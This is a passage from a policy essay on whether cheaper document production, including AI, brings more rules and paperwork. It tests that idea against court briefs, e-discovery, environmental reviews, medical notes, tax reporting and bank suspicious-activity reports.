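Chang's computing example resembles rule-making more closely than coal or roads do. Niklaus Wirth, a computer scientist, observed in 1995 that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up. Programmers can write wasteful code because their customers pay for the computers that run it. They stop only when customers complain or buy something else. A legislature is in a similar position, but the furniture maker cannot easily switch to another legislature.

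### Who pays for one more rule

Unlike a driver, who pays for the petrol, a legislature counts what one more rule costs firms only as far as it cares about them, whether because it wants a healthy economy or because firms fund campaigns. Adding this to Mulligan and Shleifer's model shows how much it matters. Let the political value of a rule per dispute be

b = v − w × k

where v is its value to the people who want it, k is what it costs firms to comply, and w is the weight that the legislature gives to that cost. With a weight of 0, it ignores firms. With a weight of 1, it counts a dollar of their money as a dollar. Above 1, it cares more about their costs than about the benefits to others.

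In the example below, v is $100, the government's cost per dispute is $20, and AI cuts the compliance cost from $50 to $14. The third column assumes that the amount of law responds to a rule's net value the way it responds to population across US states. The last column assumes that each rule takes 28 hours instead of 100.

| Weight on firms' costs | Net value before and after AI ($) | Growth in rules | Rebound |
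|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 → 80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 67.50 → 76.50 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 55 → 73 | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 30 → 66 | 28% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 5 → 59 | 115% | 45% |

A legislature that ignores firms' costs makes no more rules than before. The rebound is largest in the legislature friendliest to business, because it can now pass the many useful rules it had rejected to spare firms the expense. If Chang is right, rules should increase fastest where business lobbies were strongest, and least where governments already regulated freely. A study could check this by comparing states as AI spreads.

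The percentages are only an illustration. They are based on a relationship between population and the length of statutes, which may not hold for compliance costs, and they leave out firms' demand for protection and the effect of costs that nobody notices. But in this model, a full rebound, with rules growing to 3.6 times their old number, would require compliance costs to have cancelled out nearly all of the net value of rules before AI. That could be true in a few heavily contested areas, but it is unlikely across all rules.

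Rule-makers do pay some of the costs themselves. If an agency receives one solvent report a year from each of 10,000 workshops and spends five minutes reading each, the work takes less than half of one employee's time. Weekly reports would require more than 20 full-time staff. The agency has to pay them from its own budget, so the expense restrains it even if it doesn't care about the workshops' costs. AI can lower this expense too, and an agency that collects reports without reading them hardly bears it.

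## What earlier digitization did to paperwork

Computers have already made many documents cheaper to write, copy and send, so there is some evidence of how courts, agencies and firms respond. Chang says that legal technology has consistently created more work for lawyers, citing word processing and the exchange of digital evidence. Testing that claim requires knowing whether each document became cheaper to produce, whether people then had to produce more, whether the lower cost was the reason, and whether the extra material did any good. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to establish all of this.

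### Court briefs and word processors

US federal appeals courts used to limit each side's main brief (its written argument) to 50 pages, which worked while lawyers used typewriters. Struve (2014), who was the reporter of the committee that drafts the courts' rules, describes in *A short history of the 1998 amendment to Rule 32* how the limit stopped working.

In 1994 printing experts told the committee that a 50-page brief from a 1970 office typewriter held about 12,500 words. On a computer, narrow letters take up less room than wide ones, so 50 pages could hold well over 14,000 words, and lawyers could fit in more by tightening the spacing between lines and letters. The committee concluded that computers had made the page limit "virtually meaningless".

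The committee that drafts the federal appellate rules spent most of the 1990s looking for a replacement for the page limit on briefs. It considered a maximum of 11 characters per inch, then a maximum number of words per page. A cap of 90,000 characters per brief failed because some word processors counted spaces and others didn't. In 1998 the courts adopted a limit of 14,000 words.

The committee believed that the 14,000-word limit equalled 50 pages, at 280 words a page. A study of older briefs later found that they averaged about 250 words a page, or 12,500 words in 50 pages. The courts had therefore raised the limit by 12 per cent without meaning to. The committee had proposed 12,500 words in 1994, but gave way when lawyers complained that this would shorten their briefs. In 1997 some members wanted 13,000, and others preferred not to reopen the argument. The limit came down to 13,000 words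 in December 2016, which dismayed some appellate lawyers, according to Roberts, in *New Word Limits For Federal Appellate Briefs*. Page limits still apply to documents written by hand or on a typewriter, according to a notice from the First Circuit (2016), one of the appeals courts.

Chang cites the committee's 1998 note as evidence that word processors made legal documents longer and more detailed. The note supports only the narrower point that more text fits on a page. Briefs may well have grown, but the higher limit came from a wrong conversion factor and from lawyers' objections, and nobody argued for it on the ground that writing had become easier. Computers did cause the move away from counting pages. Under a page limit, the firm with the best typesetting could say more than its opponent, and the committee wanted to stop that.

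Nobody seems to have measured whether judges now get better briefs. Some committee members thought that a longer brief could help the court and that cutting off a useful argument was worse than letting a few lawyers ramble.

AI should weaken the word limit less than computers weakened the page limit. A model can write 100,000 words in minutes, but the judge still receives at most 13,000. An agency could similarly protect the furniture maker by capping the number of questions on its solvent form.

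Legal research may suit Chang's argument better than briefs do. After Lexis introduced computerized searching in 1973, lawyers needed less time to find relevant cases. Chang cites a 1978 article which observed that the new tools raised expectations of thoroughness. Faster searching could plausibly have expanded the work in this way without new legislation, because a lawyer who might sensibly skip a week-long search looks careless skipping one that takes minutes.

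### Digital evidence in lawsuits

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. This is called electronic discovery when the documents are emails and other digital files. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the research organization RAND studied what it costs, using figures from eight very large companies for 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. The companies chose the cases, so the results may not apply to other firms.

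In a typical case, finding and gathering the files took 8 per cent of the money, processing them, for instance by removing duplicates, took 19 per cent, and review took the other 73 per cent. In review, lawyers decide which documents are relevant and which they may withhold as confidential.

Computers made the files easy to collect but did little to speed up reading. The most optimistic claim for a human reviewer was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 600 words in that time and understand half of them. Reviewers also disagreed about which documents were relevant. In one experiment, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions reviewed 28,000 documents grouped into 12,000 families. One team judged 23 per cent of the families relevant to the case, and another 54 per cent.

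Predictive coding, also known as technology-assisted review, was supposed to solve this. Lawyers label a sample of documents, and the software uses them to estimate how likely each remaining document is to be relevant. The lawyers check some of its estimates and correct any mistakes, and the software tries again until it and the lawyers rarely disagree. They then read only the documents it selects. The few studies available in 2012 suggested that it found at least as many relevant documents as people did. One, by the software company Equivio, estimated that it would have saved about 80 per cent of lawyers' review hours.

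Suppose a company spends $1 million on producing documents, including $730,000 for review. Cutting review costs by 80 per cent would bring them down to $146,000 and the total to $416,000, excluding software. If costs rise in proportion to the number of documents, the company would be spending $1 million again once it had to produce 2.4 times as many.

None of the eight companies in RAND's study used predictive coding at the time. Outside law firms earned about 70 per cent of the money spent on producing documents and stood to lose income if the method spread. Pace and Zakaras thought the lack of court approval was the bigger obstacle, because few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend the method before a judge. A saving that is technically possible can therefore take years to arrive, and this may also be true of savings from AI in compliance.

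Chang argues that assisted review did not reduce discovery costs or legal labour, because it made larger document sets practical and so widened what parties could demand. Such a rebound could well have happened, but the RAND study that Chang cites on the cost of discovery is not evidence of it, because the study describes a time before firms used the tool. The volume of material had already grown before assisted review made reading easier, because businesses had moved from paper to email, which made writing easier.

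Chang also says that courts approved predictive coding because it allowed more thorough review. In the 2012 New York decision cited for this, the judge did call the method better than most alternatives, but added "without nearly as much cost", so the saving was also a consideration.

The companies also described the cost of preserving documents, which faster review does not reduce. A firm that expects a lawsuit has to preserve anything that might be relevant. Most of the people Pace and Zakaras interviewed admitted that their firms did not track this cost, and some believed it exceeded the cost of producing documents. Courts disagreed about how much a firm had to keep, and a firm that kept too little risked heavy sanctions, so firms kept too much. Banks have a similar incentive to report too many payments as suspicious. Digital storage makes it practical to keep everything, but the reason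 to do so is fear of punishment, so clearer rules would probably reduce what firms keep more than better software would.

### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970, US agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or approve a project likely to affect the environment significantly, such as a large mine. Most early statements from highway departments had fewer than 15 pages.

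Between 2013 and 2017, the average final environmental impact statement had 669 pages, according to *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. A few very long statements raised the average, but the median was still 445 pages. Appendices averaged another 1,037 pages. Federal guidelines at the time recommended fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, but only a quarter of the statements had 300 pages or fewer.

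Impact statements have grown longer in other countries too. *Does size matter?*, a study of Brazilian impact statements, found that they averaged 2,993 pages, far more than early ones. Their length probably depends on the project's size, sector and location.

Computers may have helped make statements longer, but nobody has shown by how much. The council listed possible reasons for their length, including technical complexity, the needs of several agencies at once and the risk of lawsuits. It did not test any of them, and word processing was not on the list. The risk of lawsuits is a strong candidate, because an opponent can ask a court to send a statement back if it overlooks an effect. If this explanation is right, the courts gave agencies a reason to write more, and computers let them at least try to answer every conceivable objection, a task that was impossible with typewriters.

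The total cost of an environmental impact statement probably did not fall much. The Department of Energy paid contractors $220 million for 38 statements between 2003 and 2012, an average of nearly $6 million each. Most of that presumably went on surveys and analysis, which word processors don't replace.

Individual statements were long, but agencies issued fewer of them. According to Nicholson (2025), in *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, they issued 306 final statements in 2004, 78 in 2023 and 123 in 2024. For the total number of pages in 2023 to match 2004, the average statement would have had to be almost four times as long. Most projects now go through a shorter review. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, examined about 32,000 reviews of energy projects and other energy-related decisions and found that agencies had placed 91 per cent in the lightest category, which takes days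 or weeks. Looking only at the longest documents therefore exaggerates how much the paperwork has grown.

Environmental reviews still took years after decades of faster writing. The median time from the announcement of a review to the final statement was 3.2 years for those finished between 2010 and 2018, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). It rose to 3.6 years in 2019 and fell to 2.2 years in 2024. Nicholson's report gives a 2024 median of 2.8 years for a sample that includes supplementary statements. The report puts the share finished within two years at 52.5 per cent in one passage and 33 per cent in another, but only 33 per cent is compatible with a median of 2.8 years.

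Some of the improvement may not be real. The forum post *Why Did NEPA Peak in 2016?* points out that the whole reduction came between the announcement and the first draft. Agencies may be doing more of the work before they announce the review, when the time isn't counted.

### What the 2023 page limits did

In 2023 Congress turned the old recommendations into law. A statement may be up to 150 pages long, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency must finish it within two years unless it extends the deadline.

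Zapatka and Landau compared statements on energy projects from before and after the law. They measured length in words, as the appeals courts do, and counted every 500 words of main text as a page, so their figures are not comparable with the council's. The median length fell by about 18 per cent, from 260 pages to 212. Of the statements issued since the law, 32 per cent are within 150 pages, another 33 per cent are within 300, and 35 per cent exceed the higher limit of 300.

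The limits probably had some effect, but the comparison does not prove it, because statements were already getting shorter. When the Council on Environmental Quality (2020) added 88 statements to its earlier sample, the average length of a draft fell from 586 pages to 575, so the added drafts must have averaged about 500 pages.

The limits also exclude appendices, which Zapatka and Landau did not examine. An agency that needs to cut 48 pages can move them to the appendices, which already averaged a thousand pages. Text over a court's word limit never reaches the judge, but an opponent looking for a mistake will read the appendix.

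The law has not made the process easy either. The Department of the Interior (2026) still described it as potentially "lengthy, disjointed, and costly" for complex projects. It is still unknown whether shorter statements lead to better or worse decisions.

Reusing earlier work seems to save more time than writing faster. An agency can publish one broad review, say of solar power across a region, and build on it for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that a full statement building on a broad review took a median of 593 days, against 1,087 for an ordinary one. The broad review itself took 914 days, so on these figures two projects that build on it would save more days than that. The samples are small and calendar days don't measure hours of work, so the true figure could be different. Only about 12 per cent of the clean-energy reviews that Zapatka and Landau examined at the two more demanding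 levels were broad reviews or built on one.

Agencies could share more if they organized their documents the same way. The Bureau of Land Management puts a project's effect on the view under "Visual Resources", the Department of Energy under "Aesthetics" and the Forest Service under "Scenic Resources". Computers let each agency write its chapter faster but gave none of them a reason to use the same heading.

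### Doctors' notes

Electronic health records offer better evidence that documents can get longer when text takes less effort to produce. Doctors can fill in a template with a click or copy yesterday's note into today's. In 2021 Adam Rule and colleagues published an analysis of 2.7 million outpatient notes from one American academic medical centre. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, a rise of 60 per cent. In 2018 doctors and other staff typed less than a third of the average note, and the rest came from templates or copying.

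Doctors could not have written most of that text by hand, so the software is clearly part of the cause, but it is not the whole cause. N. Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst reported in 2018 that American doctors' notes were nearly four times as long as those in other countries, even among users of the same company's software. They blamed American billing and regulation, which had long required doctors to document many details to justify a payment.

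In 2021 the United States cut the documentation that doctors need to bill for an office visit, which offered a test of whether the rules were responsible for the paperwork. Nate Apathy and colleagues found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time doctors spent on records over the following months. A few months is a short time to change habits, and hospitals also had to rebuild their templates. Still, the result suggests that removing a requirement does not immediately remove the work, because keeping an existing template takes no effort.

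Longer notes do not necessarily help patients. Copying paragraphs from previous visits saves the writer time, but every colleague who later opens the record has to search through the copied text for the new symptom.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are the newest step. A randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, assigned 238 doctors to one of two such tools or to a control group. One tool cut the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10 per cent compared with the control group, and the other had no clear effect. Doctors still have to check the draft, and writing notes is only part of their desk work. The trial could not show whether insurers will ask for more detail once notes take less time to write, which could offset the time saved.

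### Quarterly tax reports in Britain

In 2015 the British government promised to abolish the annual tax return. The programme that followed, Making Tax Digital, has instead increased the number of reports many people send. Since April 2026, self-employed people and landlords with more than £50,000 a year in gross income from those activities have had to keep digital records and use software to send the tax authority a summary every quarter. They still file a return at the end of the year. The threshold will fall to £30,000 in 2027 and £20,000 in 2028.

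Five submissions can take less than five times the work of one, because the quarterly summaries contain only totals, which the software can produce from the records. If a return used to take ten hours and each of the four summaries takes one, the total stays the same when the year-end return takes six. Someone who already used accounting software may manage that easily, but a landlord who kept receipts in a box has to buy a program and learn it.

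Here cheap reporting clearly made the extra demand possible. Ministers designed the software and the quarterly summaries as one policy, and few would have proposed quarterly summaries on paper. They wanted to reduce mistakes by getting people to record transactions soon after they happen. The first summaries were due on 7 August 2026, but the first year-end returns under the new system are not due until January 2028, so any effect on mistakes in those returns will take longer to appear.

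### Tax returns that fill themselves in

Denmark used the same kind of technology to reduce the work of filing taxes. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person to the tax agency, which works out the tax and puts a statement online. Someone with nothing to correct does not have to reply. In Estonia, people do have to confirm the return, but most of the figures are already filled in, and a simple case takes a few minutes.

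The tax authorities also get better information. Henrik Kleven and colleagues used an experiment in which the Danish tax agency audited a random half of a random sample of just over 40,000 taxpayers. They reported in 2011 that people evaded almost no tax on income somebody else had reported, and a good deal on income they reported themselves. The reports from employers and banks account for the low evasion, and pre-filling lets taxpayers benefit from those reports too.

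Some of the work moves to the organizations that report the information. An employer's payroll system already records what each worker was paid, so sending the figures in bulk adds little work. The United States collects much of the same information, including the billions of brokers' forms that push up its paperwork total, yet most Americans still have to enter their income on a return. The difference is mainly whether the government uses the information it already has.

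The method works less well for business income. No employer or bank can tell the Danish agency which of the furniture maker's purchases were for the workshop and which for the owner's kitchen, so self-employed people still have to supply their own figures.

### Causes and coincidences

| Case | Cost of one document | Amount produced | Was low cost the reason? | Did the result improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
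| Court briefs | Fell | Limit rose 12%, then fell | No, a counting mistake | Fairer limit, quality unknown |
| Digital evidence | Fell for collecting, later for review | Rose | Partly, because email is cheap to write | Software at least matched human reviewers |
| Impact statements | Little sign of a large fall | Longer than in the 1970s, but fewer | Unproven | Unknown |
| Doctors' notes | Fell | Up 60% per note in nine years | Partly, together with billing rules | Doubtful |
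| British tax reports | Falls for software users | From one a year to five | It made the demand possible | Too early to know |
| Pre-filled returns | Almost nothing for simple cases | Less work for taxpayers | Reuse of data was | Little evasion on reported income |

The British tax reform comes closest to what Chang predicts for regulation, because a government saw that reporting could become cheaper and asked for more of it. Doctors' notes are also good evidence that software made paperwork longer, although the users of the software produced the extra text, and payment rules gave them a reason to. Impact statements grew longer after computers arrived, but that doesn't show that computers were the cause, because the list of environmental concerns and the risk of a lawsuit had grown too.

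None of the cases properly measures a rebound, because none compares the total hours of work with what they would have been without the technology. The comparison of doctors' notes across countries offers a practical way to get closer to that measurement, because the software was the same but the rules differed. For AI, researchers could compare two states whose firms use the same compliance tools but whose legislatures face different limits on new paperwork.

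Pre-filled tax returns reduced work because the tax agency stopped asking people for information it could get elsewhere. Customs systems that let a trader file once for several agencies are based on a similar idea. In the other cases, somebody still had to produce the document, no matter how fast the machine was, and whoever wanted more paperwork could ask for it.

For the solvent report, an agency could ask varnish suppliers what they sold to each workshop, calculate the likely emissions and send the furniture maker the figure to check. The owner would have to reply only if the workshop had a filter or still had half the varnish in storage. This would require an agreed definition of a solvent, suppliers who report accurately and an agency willing to do the calculation. An AI system that fills in the present form needs none of these, so it is easier to introduce, but the agency can still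 ask for the form every week.

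## What compliance technology has changed in finance

Financial firms have used compliance technology, or RegTech, longer than most other firms, and spent more than $30 billion on it in 2020. The best evidence of how it affects firms is in *RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2024). *RegTech* studies American broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and for customers, before and after a rule that pushed some of them to improve their computer systems.

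### A rule that made brokers buy software

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule after large Ponzi schemes were discovered and the broker MF Global failed. About one broker in twenty holds its customers' money and securities itself. From 2014, these brokers had to keep controls and records showing that they always had enough capital and kept customers' assets separate from their own. Other brokers pass customers' assets to another firm, so the new duty did not apply to them. Charoenwong and colleagues compared how the two groups changed between 2010 and 2017. Their main comparison of complaints covers 3,086 brokers.

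Many affected firms still used systems they had built in-house years earlier. Those without enterprise software, which connects a company's accounts, operations and staff records, became 16 percentage points more likely than other brokers to install it. Affected firms also ran 19 per cent more servers, and their technology budgets grew by about 24 per cent. Technology-based compliance jobs grew by over 10 per cent in the paper's headline figure and by about 6 per cent in another of its calculations. Traditional compliance jobs did not fall, so the software does not seem to have replaced compliance staff.

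Afterwards, the chance that an affected broker received at least one customer complaint in a year fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to other brokers. The average was 12.8 per cent. The chance of customer-reported misconduct fell by 3.6 points. Most complaints concern matters such as unsuitable advice or unauthorized trades, which the rule did not cover. Charoenwong and colleagues think the new systems made other software worth buying, including programs that help supervisors monitor what employees tell customers.

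Suppose the main system costs $100,000, a monitoring program costs another $20,000, and the resulting drop in complaints would save $50,000. No broker would spend $120,000 to save $50,000. Once the rule has forced a broker to buy the main system, though, it can spend $20,000 more to save $50,000, which reduces the net cost of the rule from $100,000 to $70,000.

The real savings were far smaller than that. At smaller brokers, technology budgets rose by more than ten times the damages the firms avoided. Profits as a share of brokers' capital before the rule fell by 14 percentage points, about a third of the average. The fall was 21 points among the smaller nine-tenths of brokers, though that estimate is imprecise, and almost nothing among the largest tenth. Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, a summary from Kowaleski's business school, gives different figures: 3,317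 brokers, three years on either side of the rule, and a 24 per cent fall in small firms' profits.

The market also became more concentrated. Larger brokers that already had good technology became about twice as likely to buy another firm in 2014. In counties where affected brokers employed an above-average share of the industry's staff, the number of these brokers fell by about 7 per cent. This suggests that cheap compliance may not help small firms, but the result may not apply to AI. The rule made compliance more expensive, and enterprise software typically takes about a year to install, whereas a small firm can rent an AI system by the month.

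Complaints may also have fallen because regulators and auditors watched the affected firms more closely after 2014, which could have improved behaviour without any software. Charoenwong and colleagues found little sign of this. For example, complaints fell just as much at firms whose auditors tolerated wrongdoing. But they accept that attention is hard to measure and that they can't rule out this explanation. They also did not test whether customers' assets became safer, which was the purpose of the rule.

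The study found that a rule caused firms to buy technology, which doesn't show whether cheap compliance brings more rules. Computers probably made the rule possible, since the SEC could hardly have asked for moment-by-moment proof from firms that kept their books on paper. But its immediate cause was a series of frauds and failures. To test for the reverse effect, researchers would have to check whether regulators later asked more of the brokers with the best systems.

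### Reports of suspicious activity

Bank reports of suspicious activity come closer to such a test, because the basic duty has changed little while the technology has improved. Since 1996 American banks have had to report suspected money laundering and other crimes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, generally when the transactions involve at least $5,000. Banks also have to report every cash transaction above $10,000, so if the furniture maker deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row, the bank may suspect it of trying to stay under that limit.

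Banks, savings institutions and credit unions filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009). In 2025 they filed 2.193 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by about 22 per cent a year up to 2007 and 7 per cent a year since.

Totals for all filers are harder to compare, because Congress and FinCEN extended the filing duty to casinos, money transmitters and others after 2001. ABA Banking Journal (2019) put the total for 2018 at over 2.1 million reports. For 2025, Forvis Mazars gives 4.1 million, while FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million. The lower figure probably leaves out corrections and follow-up reports on the same activity, which would add about 20 per cent according to Butler's *More SARs, not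 better ones*. The two figures also cover different twelve-month periods, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

GAO asked regulators, investigators and banks why reports had quadrupled by 2007. They most often cited automated monitoring, which found far more unusual activity than staff could by hand, and penalties of up to $40 million against a few banks, which frightened the others. Bankers added that they sometimes filed reports they thought unnecessary because an examiner might criticize them for not filing. Nobody could tell GAO how much of the growth came from this "defensive filing".

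This is the best example so far of technology adding to compliance work, and banks' work grew with hardly any new rules. Banks must report whatever looks suspicious, so they have more to report when software makes more things look suspicious. The furniture maker's solvent report would not grow like this because it has a fixed number of boxes.

The number of reports can also rise without any change in technology. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. GAO calculated that if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer cash reports each year since 2014.

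### How many reports investigators use

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank that kept track, investigators followed up with questions on 4 per cent of the reports. If that share held everywhere, investigators followed up on one report for every 625 alerts.

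Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the 4 per cent figure understates how often reports are used. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. Nearly half of the FBI's active organized-crime drug investigations had a link to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. But a link may mean little, because banks and other businesses file 21.5 million cash reports a year and many suspects would appear in them anyway.

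A better sign of value is how many investigations begin with a report. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 per cent of the Internal Revenue Service's new criminal investigations began with a filing to FinCEN, and about nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, estimates that the service carried out 2,631 investigations that year. On these figures, about 275 began with a suspicious activity report, or one for every 17,000 filed. Other agencies also start cases from the reports, so the true yield is higher by an unknown amount. FinCEN said in 2022 that it could not provide full data because it was unsure how other agencies used the reports, according to Baumann (2022), in *GAO*.

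Investigators use even fewer of the cash reports. From 2014 to 2023 law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them in FinCEN's search system, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

### Why banks cry wolf

The economist Előd Takáts showed how extra reports can destroy the value of the others, like the false alarms of the boy in the fable. In the model that Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, sets out, a bank monitors transactions and gets an imperfect signal of whether each one is money laundering. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and cannot tell how suspicious the bank really was. It fines the bank for laundering that it failed to report, but never for reporting an innocent customer. The bank will therefore report even an ordinary-looking transaction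 if

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of reporting

A hypothetical bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering. Its monitoring correctly classifies 90 per cent of the laundering transactions and 90 per cent of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 90 laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones, and leaves 8,920 unflagged, including 10 that are laundering. The government discovers one in ten laundering cases that the bank doesn't report, and fines the bank $200,000 for each. Not reporting an unflagged transaction then costs the bank $22 on average (10 ÷ 8,920 × 0.1 × $200,000). If a report costs $50, the bank reports only the 1,080 flagged transactions.

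Now AI cuts the cost of a report by 72 per cent, to $14. That is less than $22, so the bank reports everything.

| | Before AI | Cheaper reports | Cheaper reports, better monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report | $50 | $14 | $14 |
| Transactions judged correctly | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Expected fine for not reporting an unflagged transaction | $22 | $22 | $11 |
| Reports filed | 1,080 | 10,000 | 590 |
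| Share of reports that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% | 16.1% |
| Launderers found by checking 500 reports | 42 | 5 | 81 |
| Total cost of reporting | $54,000 | $140,000 | $8,260 |

When only the cost of reports falls, the bank should save about $39,000, but it spends $86,000 more than before. This is a rebound of about 320 per cent without any new rules. An investigator with time to check 500 reports finds 5 launderers instead of 42, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

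The last column shows that AI could also lead to fewer reports. If it halves monitoring errors as well, an unflagged transaction becomes so unlikely to be laundering that the bank can safely leave it unreported. Whether AI floods investigators with reports therefore depends on whether its judgment of transactions improves as fast as the cost of writing reports falls.

A government could also stop banks from filing too many reports by changing their incentives. In the example, a fine below about $125,000 or a fee of $9 per report would be enough. Takáts recommends both remedies, and suggests returning the fees to the industry so that banks as a whole lose nothing. The fine must still be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Few politicians would want to propose lower fines for banks that miss money laundering. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably make reports cheaper and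 that governments might then need to charge for them.

Real banks don't report everything, and the evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports rose steeply after the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from supervisors can apparently make banks search more carefully as well as report more defensively.

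*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) cites concern about useless reports as one reason the United States and Europe have moved from fixed reporting rules towards letting banks concentrate on the greatest risks. But penalties still encourage banks to report too much. By Takáts's count, FinCEN's fines for failing to report totalled $35 million in 2004. In fiscal 2025, its penalties of all kinds exceeded $1.3 billion, most of it from TD Bank.

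### What AI has changed so far

Banks have begun to use AI agents that take a case from the first alert to a written report. Butler, who works for the information company Thomson Reuters, says this is moving from concept to deployment in 2026. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens. Butler expects a surge in reports over the next two to four years. Jim Richards, who used to run the anti-money-laundering programme at Wells Fargo, told Butler that agents will guarantee more reports but "not necessarily better" ones, because no bank has ever got into trouble for filing too many.

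Reports from banks and credit unions have not surged yet. They rose by 7.7 per cent in 2025, close to their average growth since 2007. The surge could be sudden when it comes, because a few institutions file most of the reports. The largest banks each file more than 500 a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. If four or five large banks let AI agents decide what to report, the national total would reflect how those banks set up their software.

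How much work AI saves depends on which part of the job it does. FinCEN estimates that each report takes about two hours. A Bank Policy Institute survey found 21.41 hours because it included reviewing alerts and investigating customers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The institute has an interest in a high figure, but an estimate that leaves out the investigation is clearly too low. If writing takes two of the 21 hours, an AI system that only drafts reports can save at most about a tenth of the work. A system that also reviews alerts could save much more, but it would then be making the important judgements.

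Those judgements still need checking. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work now depends less on getting information quickly than on recognizing when not to trust the AI's output. This is an opinion piece rather than a measurement, but it fits Takáts's model. Reports on weak cases tended to be unconvincing, which gave investigators one of their few clues. An AI system that writes a persuasive report about an innocent customer removes that clue.

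### How regulators have responded

US regulators have mostly reduced reporting requirements since 2025. The government abolished most of the reports in which companies had to name their true owners. FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 plan to collect details of much smaller international payments, including cryptocurrency payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. New guidance gives banks more freedom over follow-up reports. FinCEN estimates the savings from its deregulation at $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

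A wider overhaul was still a proposal in October 2026. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. Raising the reporting thresholds would be a simpler way to reduce paperwork, but it would cut cash reports much more than suspicious activity reports. Doubling both thresholds would have reduced the number of cash reports filed in 2018 by 65 per cent and the number of suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent, according to figures that GAO obtained from FinCEN.

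In some areas the government has asked for more information. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of $10,000. It later raised the threshold to $1,000. FinCEN is also preparing a new rule on how banks must identify the owners of their corporate customers (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). Without a government register for banks to rely on, a company with accounts at three banks may have to give each of them the same information.

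None of this looks much like a response to AI. The cuts fit the administration's general policy of deregulation, and the border order targeted drug cartels. So far, American bank regulation gives little support to Chang's prediction that cheaper compliance will bring more rules, although two years is a short time.

Europe offers a better example of supervisors using technology to ask for more detail. Since 2018 the European Central Bank has collected data on individual business loans, in most cases where a bank has lent the borrower at least €25,000. Supervisors could once have handled only totals for each bank. Loan-level data can serve several purposes, so supervisors may need fewer special surveys later. But banks have to keep dozens of facts about every loan in the same format and update them when they change.

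American banks also want better data on money laundering, as Haque's headline indicates, and other banks hold some of it. A launderer who uses five banks may look harmless to each of them. Since 2001 the law has let banks share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Yet only about 65,000 reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4 per cent of the total, mentioned shared information. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified what banks may share in real time to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection for such sharing into law, according to *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026). Software could have passed on the warnings years ago, but a bank's lawyers needed to know that the bank would not be sued for sending them.

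Investigators can also ask banks directly, by sending them, through FinCEN, the names of people and organizations they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. Banks then search their records for matches. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 names and got 64,259 matches, about nine per name. Because every match concerns someone an investigator already wanted to know about, cheaper searching improves this method without adding to the reports that go unread. But the method only works once investigators have a name.

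## How institutions respond to a flood of cheap filings

Banks are legally required to report suspicious payments, but comments on proposed rules, complaints and grant applications are voluntary, and until recently the effort of writing them kept their numbers down. Offices that rely on that effort to screen filings assume that anyone who spends a day on a letter has something at stake.

Broughel argues that the effort behind a comment on a proposed rule let US officials infer that the sender had a stake in the rule and something worth saying. A detailed comment took specialist knowledge and perhaps a lawyer. Now anyone can get an AI model to write one that sounds expert, so officials can infer much less from it.

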